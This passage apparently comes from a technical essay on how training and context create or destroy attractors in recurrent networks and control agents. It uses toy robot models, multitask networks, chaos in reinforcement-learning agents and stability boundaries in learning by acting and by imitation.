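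Essex and colleagues provide detailed evidence that changes in a network's weights can create and destroy attractors. In one of their 81-unit networks, two attractors disappeared between training times 508.9 and 509.0, each by merging with a saddle, and two new ones appeared between 522.3 and 522.4. They come in pairs because the network's equations are symmetric. The training patterns stayed the same throughout, and the weights moved continuously. A three-unit network had only three distinct weights, so the researchers could draw the whole surface in weight space on which the resting state at zero loses its stability. The weights crossed this surface at times of about 48, 52 and 79. The first crossing created two attractors, the second destroyed them, and the third created two again in different places. Between the second and third crossings, the network had no stored memories.

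Such a surface is a stability boundary, the set of parameter values at which a target gains or loses stability. Its location depends on the context. For the robot's left target, it lies at b = 0.385 when c is zero and at b = 0.185 when c is 0.2. An agent with b = 0.25 therefore has two targets on a level track but only one when c is 0.2. Tests limited to c between −0.1 and 0.1 will show only gradual shifts in this agent's targets. Further training that raises b to 0.30 lowers the critical tilt from 0.135 to 0.085, although it moves the left target on a level track only from −0.838 to −0.787. The same tests would now reveal a jump, but tests on a level track alone would still show only a gradual shift.

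Training can also change how strongly the agent responds to a cue. If h = b + kc, where c is the strength of the cue and k is the agent's sensitivity to it, the left target vanishes at c = (0.385 − b)/k, so doubling k halves the cue strength needed to remove the target.

The robot shows hysteresis when the context changes only if its state carries over. If a single run continues while c rises slowly and then falls, the robot moves right at h = 0.385 and does not return until h reaches −0.385. If every episode starts at −1, the robot goes left again as soon as h falls below 0.385, because nothing carries over from the previous episode. Finding the same switching point when sweeping a context up and down therefore rules out a fold only if the state carried over during the sweep. In training, the weights do carry over from one batch to the next.

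Some agents appear to use context-driven bifurcations. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes simulated agents that had to judge a second object in relation to a first, using small networks produced by artificial evolution. A fold in the network's dynamics linked the two parts of the task, and its timing and location depended on the second object's properties. The model in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* predicts that an animal approaching two equally attractive places first heads for a point between them, then turns abruptly towards one when the angle between the places reaches a critical value. That angle grows only because the animal moves, so strictly speaking it is part of the state of the animal and its surroundings, and it acts as a control parameter only for the faster activity in the brain. For a chat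 model, the prompt can be the context.

### A frozen network with fifteen tasks

The robot has one variable and a known equation, but to look for the same events in a trained network, researchers have to find the attractors numerically. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on sets of up to 15 short tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, keeps it in memory after the stimulus ends, and then responds in that direction. A fixation cue of 1 means "wait" and a cue of 0 means "respond", while a separate rule input indicates the task.

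The inputs stay constant within each period of a task, except for noise, which Driscoll and colleagues removed for the analysis. Because the network's weights are also fixed, it has a definite set of attractors in each period. To see how one set turns into another, the researchers blended the inputs of two periods in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points (states the network does not leave by itself) at every step.

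They found all three of the events described above. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, a ring of fixed points stored the direction. As the inputs changed from "wait" to "respond", the ring rotated smoothly, without a bifurcation, into an orientation in which it affected the output. The inputs were identical before the stimulus and during the memory period, so the fixed points were too. But the network settled at the centre of the ring before the stimulus and on the ring after it, because the stimulus had moved its state. A network trained on all 15 tasks had a bifurcation between two tasks with little in common. One required an immediate response towards the stimulus and the other a delayed response away from it. When the researchers blended the two rule inputs, the fixed point that governed the response jumped to a distant location.

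In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) used a network trained on the same family of 15 tasks to test part of their theory of how gradients behave near bifurcations. They kept the weights, the rule and the stimulus condition fixed and moved the fixation cue from 0 to 1. For MemoryPro, they held the cue at successive values, solved for fixed points from several starting guesses, and tracked each one as the cue changed. They judged stability from the eigenvalues of the network's linearised update. They also ran the network from many initial states.

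With the cue at 0, the network had a single stable fixed point, and all the trajectories shown converged to it. With the cue near 1, it had a ring-like family of fixed points, and different trajectories settled at different places on the ring, so the network could store the direction of the stimulus. At cue values in between, some branches of fixed points changed stability, and the network's activity was most sensitive to small changes in the weights. The weights were the same for every cue value, so the change in attractors came from the input alone.

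This differs from the smooth rotation that Driscoll and colleagues saw on the same task, in which the ring remained when the cue was at 0. Their example network had learned only MemoryPro, so training on the other 14 tasks may explain the difference, but two networks are not enough to tell. A network with only one fixed point must eventually lose the direction, so it has to respond before its state settles at that point. That seems feasible, since the response periods in the earlier study lasted only 300 to 700 milliseconds.

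The experimenters chose the path between the two cue values. During training the cue is either 0 or 1 (plus nose), and never settles at a value in between. Driscoll and colleagues warn that a bifurcation on one path between two inputs may be absent on another. This matters less for MemoryPro in the newer network, because one end of the path has a single attractor and the other has a ring of resting states. Any continuous path between them must include a bifurcation, although its position depends on the path. The warning matters more for the jump between two tasks, since a different path through other inputs might have joined their fixed points without a bifurcation.

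The ring may not be a true continuum of fixed points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that such a continuum would be fragile, because almost any small change to the network would destroy it. In the memory network analysed there, the apparent ring was a closed loop with only two fixed points, and the activity drifted very slowly along it. Driscoll and colleagues likewise count very slow states as fixed points. A slow loop stores a direction as well as a ring does for the length of a trial, but if the network ran for much longer, the activity would drift and the memory would fade. The number of targets therefore depends on how long one observes the network. Standard training reliably produces a ring, but the task does not require one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports a network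 that solves MemoryPro with a line of unstable fixed points instead.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown followed the fixed points only for MemoryPro. For the other 14 tasks, they measured only the sensitivity to the weights, and they note that a peak in this sensitivity does not necessarily mean a bifurcation. The network's responses never affect its inputs, so the attractors are patterns of internal activity rather than outcomes that an agent brings about in its surroundings. The experiment shows that an input can reorganise a trained network's attractors while its weights stay fixed. It does not show an agent exchanging one behavioural target for another, because waiting and responding are two stages of the same task.

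### Cycles and chaos

The robot on its track always comes to rest because it has only one state variable. Any such system moves downhill on some landscape, here x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. With two or more variables, such a landscape need not exist. In the steering task from the beginning, a positive velocity increases the position, but a positive position makes the controller reduce the velocity. The matrix of these influences is not symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex and the mass can oscillate. Essex and colleagues' network is an exception among recurrent networks because each pair of units has equal connections in both directions. The network therefore has an energy that falls over time, and with its weights fixed it can settle only at fixed points.

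Hazelden and Shea-Brown list five standard bifurcations of a fixed point in systems that advance in steps. Three, including the fold, involve a real eigenvalue that passes through 1, and these have counterparts in gradient flow. The other two are the flip, after which the state alternates between two values, and the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, after which it circles the old fixed point. Both can occur in an agent with fixed weights, but not in gradient flow.

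The start of an oscillation need not be abrupt. Let r be the distance from a target that an agent circles, and suppose that

dr/ds = μr − r³

When μ is negative, the agent spirals in to the target. When μ is positive, it circles at a distance of √μ, which is only 0.1 when μ is 0.01. This is a bifurcation because the attractor has changed from a point to a cycle, but an observer would see at most a slight wobble at first. If the equation is dr/ds = μr + r³ − r⁵ instead, an agent that was at rest goes straight to a cycle of radius 1 as μ passes zero. Ashwin and colleagues cite a classification by Thompson and Sieber that covers this difference. A bifurcation is "safe" if a nearby attractor replaces the old one and "dangerous" if the system goes somewhere unrelated. Only a dangerous bifurcation of behaviour produces an abrupt goal change.

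Cycles occur in trained networks. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), some memory networks settled at fixed points, some settled into cycles, and some had attractors of both kinds.

In chaotic motion, tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially, but the motion stays within a bounded region. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for chaos in agents trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. They estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical runs separate. A negative exponent means that the runs converge, while a positive one indicates chaos if volumes in the state space shrink overall, so that the motion still approaches an attractor.

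All three algorithms produced chaos in the four harder tasks, in which a simulated walker or cheetah had to stand, walk or run. In one walking task, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps. Two of the algorithms produced stable control on three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The third, Dreamer V3, produced weak chaos on these tasks too, and its agents kept moving within a region of high reward. The exponent was zero in every task when the controller took no action, so the chaos came from the trained controllers. These estimates cover 1,000 steps of noise-free simulation and use three training runs for each combination of algorithm and task.

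A chaotic agent can still have a behavioural target, but the target is a region of states, such as the many postures of a walking body. The region is predictable, but the agent's exact path through it is not. The agent's performance may vary too. Young and Pugeault found that small changes to a walker's initial state could greatly reduce its total reward, even though it did well on average. Two very different runs therefore don't show that an agent has two targets, since both may lie on the same chaotic attractor.

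Versteeg and colleagues note that systems trained for tasks are usually less chaotic than textbook examples of chaos, presumably because unpredictable behaviour is rarely useful. Chaotic attractors can also coexist, and a context can select among them. *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks* (2022) describes a random network whose recurrent connections were left untrained while only the background input to its units was varied. Depending on this input, the network had two stable fixed points, a fixed point alongside chaos, or two chaotic attractors, one fast and one slow.

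## When a jump in one system produces a jump in the other

The three-weight network and the robot on its track can be joined into a single model. Let the chain of three weights be the robot's controller. With a constant input of 1, its output is the product G, and this output pushes the robot to the right. The surroundings push the robot to the left with a constant strength κ, for instance because the track slopes. The net bias is then

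h = G − κ

and the robot's position again follows dx/ds = h + x − x³. In the earlier notation, G is the part of the bias that comes from the weights and −κ is the part that comes from the context. Training is the same as before, with weight decay of strength λ. The loss does not depend on where the robot goes, so the weights influence the behaviour and the behaviour has no influence on the weights.

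Suppose the robot rests at the right target and someone raises λ slowly, letting the weights and then the robot settle at each value. The learned solution disappears in a fold at λ = 0.4725, where G drops from 0.25 to 0. The right target disappears in a different fold, when h falls below −0.385. κ has no effect on the first fold, but it determines whether and when the second one happens.

| κ | Change in λ | G | h | Robot's resting place | Learning | Behaviour |
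|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | From 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.896 to 0.654 | 0.396 to 0.154 | 1.16 to 1.07 | Smooth | Smooth |
| 0.9 | Just past 0.389 | Stays near 0.515 | Just past −0.385 | 0.58 to −1.15 | Smooth | Jump to the left target |
| 0.3 | Just past 0.4725 | 0.25 to 0 | −0.05 to −0.30 | 0.97 to 0.79 | Jump | Same target, shifted |
| 0.5 | Just past 0.4725 | 0.25 to 0 | −0.25 to −0.50 | 0.84 to −1.19 | Jump | Jump to the left target |

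When κ is 0.9, the right target vanishes when G falls to 0.515, at λ ≈ 0.389. Raising λ from 0.38 to 0.39 lowers each weight only from 0.810 to 0.800, but the robot moves to the other end of the track. If λ keeps rising to the learning fold, the weights collapse, but the robot is already at the left target, which moves only from −1.24 to −1.30.

When κ is 0.5, the right target is still well inside the range where it exists just before the learning fold. The weights then collapse, which takes h past its critical value when G is 0.115, so the fold in learning causes the fold in behaviour. When κ is 0.3, the weights collapse in the same way, but h stops at −0.30 and the right target still exists.

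The cases also differ in what happens if λ falls again. At κ = 0.5 the change persists in the weights. G stays at zero under gradient flow, so the robot cannot return to the right target. At κ = 0.9, if λ has risen only to 0.4, G recovers completely, and a robot that starts every episode at x = 1 returns to the right target as soon as λ is below 0.389. If the robot instead stays on the track throughout, the change persists, but only in its position. The robot remains at the left target even when λ is close to zero, because h is then only 0.1 and the left target still exists.

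### When the target changes

The same arithmetic works for any κ. The learning fold removes the right target if κ lies between 0.385 and 0.635. Below this range the target survives the collapse, and above it the robot has already left the target. The range is 0.25 wide because G drops by 0.25. If the controller's output were amplified g times, so that h = gG − κ, the range would be 0.25g wide, so a stronger link from weights to behaviour lets the two jumps coincide over a wider range of κ.

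In *Coupled catastrophes*, Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014) derived a range of this kind for two systems that both follow the robot's equation, where the state x of one adds σx to the bias of the other. When the driving system passes its fold, the driven system jumps at the same moment if its own bias lies in what they call the "synchronizing window", which runs from about 0.27 to 0.44 for σ = 0.1. They were interested in questions such as whether a boom in one economy can pull a trading partner out of recession.

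They also describe a "hop" in a chain of three systems, where a jump in the first shifts the second slightly, and that shift is enough to tip the third. Performance scores can behave like the third system. Suppose an experimenter counts an episode as a success only if the robot stops at 0.9 or beyond. With κ at 0.3, the success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero at the learning fold, although the robot is still at the right target.

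In the composed example, comparing the weights before and after the collapse is enough, because G falls steadily between the two. In general, the weights might enter and leave a region where the target does not exist, which this comparison would miss. Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, proved a condition for this case when an "upstream" system drives a much faster "downstream" one, as training drives behaviour. If the driving signal stays within the range where the downstream equilibrium exists throughout the upstream jump, the downstream system follows its equilibrium smoothly. If the signal leaves that range for a while, the downstream system jumps, even if the signal later returns. A slower downstream system can avoid jumping if the signal leaves the range only briefly. The path of the weights therefore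 matters, as well as their final values, for an agent whose state carries over while it learns, but only the final values matter in the end if every episode starts afresh.

The order in which two systems jump is a poor guide to which jump caused the other. In an example from Ritchie and colleagues, strong coupling makes the downstream system jump first, which falsely suggests that it triggered the upstream jump. The robot with κ at 0.9 could mislead an observer in the same way. Its goal changes at λ = 0.389 and the weights collapse later, at 0.4725, but the change of goal cannot have caused the collapse because nothing the robot does affects the weights.

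A jump in learning replaces the agent's target if the new weights lie in a region of parameter space where the old target no longer exists. It can also do so if the old target still exists but the usual starting point now lies in a different basin. For example, with κ at 0.3, the learning fold moves the boundary between the two basins from 0.05 to 0.34. A robot that starts every episode at 0.2 therefore stops at 0.97 before the fold and at −1.13 after it, although both targets exist throughout. If neither condition holds, the agent keeps its target, though the target's position may shift.

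Behaviour can jump without a jump in learning. With only two weights in the chain, G equals 1 − λ and declines continuously to zero, but a robot with κ = 0.5 still loses its right target abruptly at λ = 0.885.

### Why large weight changes can be invisible

The distance the weights move is a poor predictor of which of these outcomes will occur. At the learning fold, all three weights go from 0.63 to 0, a distance of 1.09 in weight space. Reversing the signs of two of them instead would move the weights 1.78 but leave G, and so the robot, unchanged. With κ at 0.9, a move of only 0.016, between λ = 0.38 and λ = 0.39, changes the robot's goal.

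The sign reversal is a parameter symmetry, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines as a transformation of the parameters that leaves the function the network computes unchanged, whatever the parameter values. Renumbering the network's units is another example. To exchange units 1 and 2 in the steering network, we swap their input weights in m, their output weights in z, and both their rows and their columns in W. Both the rows and the columns of W must be swapped because, as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes, the same units send and receive the recurrent signals.

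Sign reversals work in the steering network because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). If all of a unit's incoming weights change sign, so does its activity, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the effect on the other units. The unit's connection to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it changes sign twice and stays the same. Renumbering is possible with any kind of unit, whereas sign reversals depend on the response function, as *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out. ReLU units have a different symmetry, which multiplies the incoming weights by a positive factor and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor.

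Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, proved that recurrent networks with units like tanh have no further symmetries, except at exceptional values of the weights. A network with n units therefore has 2ⁿ·n! versions that respond identically to every sequence of inputs if they start with zero activity. The steering network has 100 units, so it has about 10¹⁸⁸ versions, all of which take the mass along the same path.

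These symmetries matter most when comparing separate training runs, because two runs that find the same controller will almost certainly number its units differently. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore uses a distance between weight matrices that ignores the numbering. That distance would still treat two tanh networks as different if they differed only in signs. The problem hardly arises within one run under gradient flow, because the weights move continuously and would have to pass through networks that behave differently to get from one renumbered or sign-reversed version to another.

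Some weight changes are harmless only for a particular task. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) rewrote the connection matrices of trained recurrent networks in coordinates that separate a set of basic activity patterns from the one-way couplings between them, and then deleted groups of couplings. One network with 72 units had learned to store eight symbols and replay them without further input. Deleting the couplings among the weaker patterns left its replay accuracy at 100 per cent, but deleting those from the weaker patterns to the stronger ones reduced it to 64 per cent, where chance is 50. In networks that generate sine waves, deleting the couplings among the weaker patterns also ruined performance. Dräger concludes that the raw distance between two sets of weights can be misleading, because large changes can preserve behaviour and small ones can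 destroy it. The networks were few and small, and some deletions may have been harmless only because the task never used the affected directions of activity, so the same deletions might change behaviour on other inputs.

Networks that perform equally well in training can also have different attractors. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit networks, each with four weights. The state had to start at (1, 0) and be at (0, 1) at time 10. Some networks had an attractor close to (0, 1), some had a cycle that passed near it, and in others the state passed through it before settling at zero. The loss depended on the state only at time 10, so it was nearly the same for all three kinds of network.

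The researchers then mapped the loss on a plane through the four-dimensional weight space that accounted for 94 per cent of the variation among all the solutions, and drew the bifurcations of the network's activity on the same map. Some solutions formed separate islands of low loss, while others lay along a continuous band that was crossed by a bifurcation. A network moving along this band could therefore change from one set of attractors to another while its loss stayed low.

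### Tests that assign a change to a level

When an agent's behaviour differs sharply between two checkpoints (copies of its parameters saved during training, or after training at two settings), the loss curve is not enough to determine what happened. In the composed example, the loss has no kink at λ = 0.389, where the robot with κ = 0.9 changes its goal. Learning can also be abrupt without showing in the loss curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) broke down the loss of models trained on arithmetic and on English text, and found groups of related examples on which the models improved suddenly while the total loss looked smooth.

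**Running frozen checkpoints from many starting states** gives a more direct answer. With κ at 0.9, the weights trained at λ = 0.38 take a robot from x = 1 to 0.67, while those trained at 0.39 take it to −1.16. The starting states should include the old resting place, here 0.67, to rule out a shift in the basins alone. The runs also have to be long, because this robot needs nearly 50 time units to reach the left side. The test shows that the attractors changed between the checkpoints, but not whether learning jumped, since the robot with κ at 0.5 gives the same kind of result on either side of the learning fold. In a system with 102 state variables, like the steering task, no practical number of starting states can rule out a target with a small basin.

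Experiments with simulated walking bodies show why the starting states matter. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried 1,000 alternative next updates on each of 600 controllers trained by three reinforcement-learning algorithms. For many controllers, a single update could cut the total reward to less than half its usual value, and for some, up to about a tenth of the updates did so. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) found that reward often drops sharply along the direction in which training moves the weights. In the walking tasks, a failing controller typically moved almost exactly like a successful one until it made a sudden misstep. The gait may have stopped being an attractor, or the body may have left a basin of attraction that still existed. The reward alone is not enough to tell these apart, but starting the updated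 controller in mid-stride, from states that the successful one passed through, would help.

**Varying the context while the weights stay fixed** ensures that any jump comes from the agent and its surroundings. In the composed example, the right target vanishes when κ exceeds G + 0.385. This threshold is 0.635 for weights saved just before the learning fold and 0.385 for weights saved just after it. The damage is hard to see in ordinary operation at κ = 0.3, but the sweep shows that the slope can increase by only 0.085 after the fold before the robot changes its goal, compared with 0.335 before it. Finding such a boundary does not show that training ever crossed it.

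Turner and colleagues used a similar test on networks trained to identify the stronger of two pulses. One network stored the first pulse by settling at a nearly fixed point, and another by settling into a cycle. Both did well within the range of pulses and delays used in training. With stronger pulses and longer delays, the second network's output began to oscillate.

**Interpolating between adjacent checkpoints** means running agents whose weights are a blend of the two, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, as α goes from 0 to 1. With κ at 0.9, the right target disappears 87 per cent of the way from the weights for λ = 0.38 to those for λ = 0.39. With κ at 0.5, it disappears 23 per cent of the way across the learning fold. With κ at 0.3, it moves continuously from 0.97 to 0.79. A break shows that the straight line between the checkpoints crosses a stability boundary. Training may have followed a different path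 and crossed that boundary elsewhere, or crossed several boundaries.

Parameter symmetries can make the result of interpolating between controllers meaningless. The weights (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8, 0.8) control the robot identically, but halfway between them is (0, 0, 0.8), where G is zero. With κ at 0.5, the robot would lose its right target midway and regain it by the end. Rahn and colleagues blended controllers of similar quality and found that the reward often collapsed between controllers from different runs. It almost never collapsed between controllers from the same run, even when at least 100,000 training steps separated them. A similar symmetry effect may explain part of this finding. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, though steady reward does not prove that the attractors stayed the same.

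According to *BUMP* (2026), when the units of two separately trained image classifiers have been matched up, blends close to one classifier can also outperform it. The quality of a blend therefore doesn't show what the agent could do at any point in training.

**Retraining under slightly different settings** tests the learning process itself. As in the weight-decay example, the runs should start from trained weights, so that a collapse at one setting but not at its neighbour reveals a fold. Holding each setting until training settles is better than raising it continuously. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) explains that when a control parameter drifts at a slow rate ε, the system jumps only after passing the fold, with a delay proportional to ε^(2/3). Making the sweep eight times slower therefore reduces the delay only by a factor of four.

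Runs that start from fresh random weights are harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on each of three tasks and found several kinds of solution to each task among networks with identical settings. A difference between two runs at different settings could therefore be due to chance. Using the same initial weights and order of training data removes this source of variation, but the boundary between two basins of the learning process may still have moved past the starting point, as it did near λ = 0.046.

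The cases differ most clearly in what happens as the two values of λ are brought closer together. Around λ = 0.389, with κ at 0.9, the difference between the two runs' final weights approaches zero, while the robot's resting places remain about 1.73 apart. Around λ = 0.4725, the final weights remain 1.09 apart however small the difference in λ, and κ determines whether the robot ends up somewhere else.

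## Training that crosses a stability boundary of behaviour

In the model that joined three weights to a robot, the loss did not depend on where the robot went. When an agent learns by acting, its loss does depend on the outcome of its actions. This loss may change sharply when training creates or destroys a behavioural target, depending on how long the episodes last, where they start and what the loss measures. We begin with the steering task of Ger and Barak, because we can calculate where its stability boundary lies. In this task, a network receives only the position of a mass and has to bring the mass to rest at the origin.

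### Where the origin becomes stable

Take first the simpler controller that can sense velocity, with the push u = −k₁q − k₂v. Each step multiplies the position and velocity by the matrix

[[1, 1], [−k₁, 1 − k₂]]

whose eigenvalues λ satisfy

λ² − (2 − k₂)λ + (1 − k₂ + k₁) = 0

The mass settles at the origin if both eigenvalues have a modulus below 1, so that they lie inside the unit circle in the complex plane. This is true exactly when

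0 < k₁ < k₂ < 2 + k₁/2

which describes a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). The origin loses its stability differently on each side of the triangle. Where k₁ = 0, one eigenvalue equals 1 and nothing pulls the mass back to the origin. Where k₁ = k₂, a complex pair reaches the unit circle and the mass swings for ever without the swing growing or shrinking. On the remaining side one eigenvalue equals −1, and beyond it the mass jumps back and forth across the origin, further each time.

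With gains of (0.1, 0), the eigenvalues are a complex pair whose product is 1.1. Their modulus is √1.1, or about 1.049, so the swing grows about elevenfold in 50 steps. With gains of (0.1, 0.2), the modulus is √0.9, or about 0.949, and the swing shrinks to 7 per cent of its original size in 50 steps. If k₂ is zero, no value of k₁ lies inside the triangle, so a controller that reacts only to the current position cannot bring the mass to rest.

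Ger and Barak's network has to work out the velocity from earlier positions. A controller that remembers one previous position shows how this can succeed. Let its push be

u = −a q + c q₋₁

where q₋₁ is the position one step earlier. This is the simplest case of a reduced network that Ger and Barak analyse, with a standing for the direct path from input to output and c for the path through the recurrent connections. For c between 0 and 1, the origin is stable exactly when

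c < a < 2c − c²

No value of a meets this condition when c is zero. When a is 0.3, c has to lie between 0.163 and 0.3.

### Three stages of learning by acting

Ger and Barak started their network with weak random connections and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. They capped the length of the gradient, which can explode when the behaviour is unstable. The loss fell quickly, stayed almost level for a long time and then fell again.

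To explain this, they analysed a simplified version with linear units, fixed input weights and a rank-one matrix of recurrent connections. They treated the network and the mass as a single system and followed its eigenvalues during training. At most three of these eigenvalues affect the motion of the mass.

During the first stage, the network learns to push against the current position. The recurrent connections hardly matter yet, and the important eigenvalues are 1 ± √σ, where σ is the overlap between the input and output weights (the sum of the products mᵢzᵢ). The push is then σq, so −σ takes the place of k₁, and k₂ is zero. The system is unstable whatever the sign of σ, but the loss is much larger when σ is positive. A deviation from the origin grows about 900,000-fold in 50 steps if σ is 0.1, but only elevenfold if σ is −0.1. Networks that started with different overlaps all finished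 the first stage with a small negative one, which makes the mass swing about the origin more and more widely.

During the plateau that follows, the recurrent weights grow, which gives the network a memory from which it can infer the velocity. The plateau ends when the dominant complex pair of eigenvalues enters the unit circle. The mass still swings many times, but the swings now die away, so the origin has become an attractor. In the last stage the loss drops again as the network learns to bring the mass to the origin quickly and without oscillation. A real eigenvalue that was negligible until then grows and begins to affect the motion.

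The nonlinear network showed the same timing. Ger and Barak fitted the formula −k₁q − k₂v to the pushes the network made at different times in training, and the fitted gains entered the stable region as the plateau ended. The formula is exact only for linear networks whose joint motion with the mass is effectively two-dimensional, but it fitted the linear version accurately throughout the plateau.

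Progress is slow during the plateau because the weights that reduce error early in an episode differ from those that reduce it later. A stronger direct push reduces the error in the first few steps but makes the later swings grow faster. Ger and Barak represented this conflict with a weighted sum of a short-term loss, the error at the third step, and a long-term loss, the modulus of the dominant eigenvalue. Descending only the short-term loss moved the eigenvalue further from the real axis and deeper into instability, while descending only the long-term loss moved it straight towards the real axis. Descending a mixture of the two made the eigenvalue spiral inward, much as it does in real training.

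This account was tested by training copies of one network with different episode lengths. Short episodes pushed the eigenvalue up, away from stability, and long ones brought it down, as expected from the mixture. A training setting can therefore determine whether the weights move towards the stability boundary.

With plain gradient descent, the output weights alternated between values that suited the start of the episode and values that suited its end, so the eigenvalue zigzagged. The optimiser Adam removed the zigzag, and any remaining plateaus were usually shorter. The length of a plateau in the loss is therefore weak evidence about the stability boundary, whose position depends only on the weights and the task.

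The crossing is a bifurcation of behaviour, but as with the simpler controller, swings on either side of the boundary look much alike within 50 steps. The average error over an episode therefore has no kink there, so the crossing itself doesn't explain why the loss falls faster afterwards. Ger and Barak attribute the faster fall to the output weights, which they say can grow safely once the network has formed an estimate of the velocity, whereas stronger pushes before then would have made the swings worse.

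The same stages appeared after several changes to the set-up, including continuous-time networks and penalties on forceful pushes. Ger and Barak also trained linear networks to track a two-dimensional target whose motion was a sum of four sine waves, with frequencies from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. The loss fell in steps, one for each frequency, from the slowest to the fastest. While the network was learning the second frequency, its tracking of the first temporarily worsened. These tasks are all linear apart from the network's own units, and the training used exact gradients, so agents that learn from sparse rewards in more complicated environments may behave differently.

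### Learning by imitation

Ger and Barak trained a student network to imitate an expert on random inputs, starting from the same weights as the network that learned by acting. At intervals they connected the student to the mass and measured its steering error. The error fell at first, much as it did for the network that learned by acting, then rose to a sharp peak before falling again. The imitation loss hardly reflected these changes. It fell by about a factor of ten, while the steering error fell by a factor of about 10,000.

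The controller with one remembered position reproduces the effect. Suppose the expert has a = 0.3 and c = 0.2, and the inputs are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The student's average squared error is then

(a − 0.3)² + (c − 0.2)²

A student network is likely to learn a before c, because c depends on the recurrent weights, which start out small. The table shows a student that learns a completely before it starts to learn c.

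| a | c | Imitation loss | Modulus of the largest eigenvalue | Size of a swing after 50 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 1 | No swing (the mass drifts at constant speed) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.140 | 706 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.063 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.09 |

Learning the value of a removes more than two thirds of the imitation loss, but it also changes the mass's motion from a drift to an oscillation of growing amplitude. The origin becomes stable only when c reaches 0.163, and by then the loss has already fallen to about 1 per cent of its initial value. The loss is a smooth quadratic function of a and c, with no distinguishing feature at the point where the behaviour changes. Ger and Barak explain the peak in their experiment in a similar way, saying that imitation lets the output weights grow before the network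 has a usable estimate of the velocity.

The student's training inputs also matter. In the tracking task, students trained on random noise learned unstable or ineffective control. Students succeeded only when they trained on inputs from episodes in which the expert was steering.

Training on expert data does not guarantee stable behaviour either. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a student's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even if the environment is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Either expert would destabilise the other's environment, and the student cannot tell from the data which environment it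 is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth deterministic student that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of them. The problem does not arise if the expert's data are spread widely enough over the possible states. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that students could do better by committing to several actions at a time.

A student can cross such boundaries many times in one run. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate an expert that controls a simulated walking body, and tested them in episodes of 1,000 steps. The reward swung wildly, sometimes between one update and the next, but the imitation loss fell smoothly and did not reveal the failures. The swings persisted even with fresh expert data at every step, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Averaging the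 weights over recent updates greatly reduced the swings, which suggests that noise in individual updates caused them. As in the earlier walking experiments, the reward alone does not show whether the gait stopped being an attractor.

### Which losses change sharply at the boundary

A system with one variable and one gain makes it possible to compare several losses exactly. Let the state x grow by itself at a rate of 1 and let the controller apply the push u = −kx, so that

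dx/dt = (1 − k)x,  x(0) = 1

The state returns to zero if k is above 1 and runs away if k is below 1. Suppose that the cost is the total of x² + u² over all future time. For k above 1 it equals

J = (1 + k²) / (2(k − 1))

J is smallest at k = 1 + √2, or about 2.414. It grows without limit as k falls towards 1 and is infinite for every smaller k. Gradient flow that starts from a stable controller cannot reach the boundary, because the cost would have to rise, so the cost acts as a barrier. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews how this property helps guarantee that training with suitable steps keeps a linear controller stable until it reaches the best one. But training cannot start from an unstable controller, such as k = 0.5, because the cost there is infinite and has no gradient to follow.

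If the episode ends at time T, the cost becomes

J_T = (1 + k²)(1 − e^(−2(k−1)T)) / (2(k − 1))

The loss passes smoothly through 2T at k = 1, so training can start from an unstable controller and cross the boundary without a jump in the loss. When T is large, however, the slope is very steep. For T = 50, the loss is about 200,000 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 1 and 11 at k = 1.1.

A short episode can even make an unstable controller the best one. The best gain is 1 when the episode length T is 1, higher when T is longer, and only about 0.3 when T is 0.5. At T = 0.5, the controller saves effort by pushing weakly, and the episode ends before the instability adds much to the loss. If the episodes were gradually lengthened, the best gain would rise through 1 at T = 1, where the behaviour would bifurcate while the loss changed smoothly.

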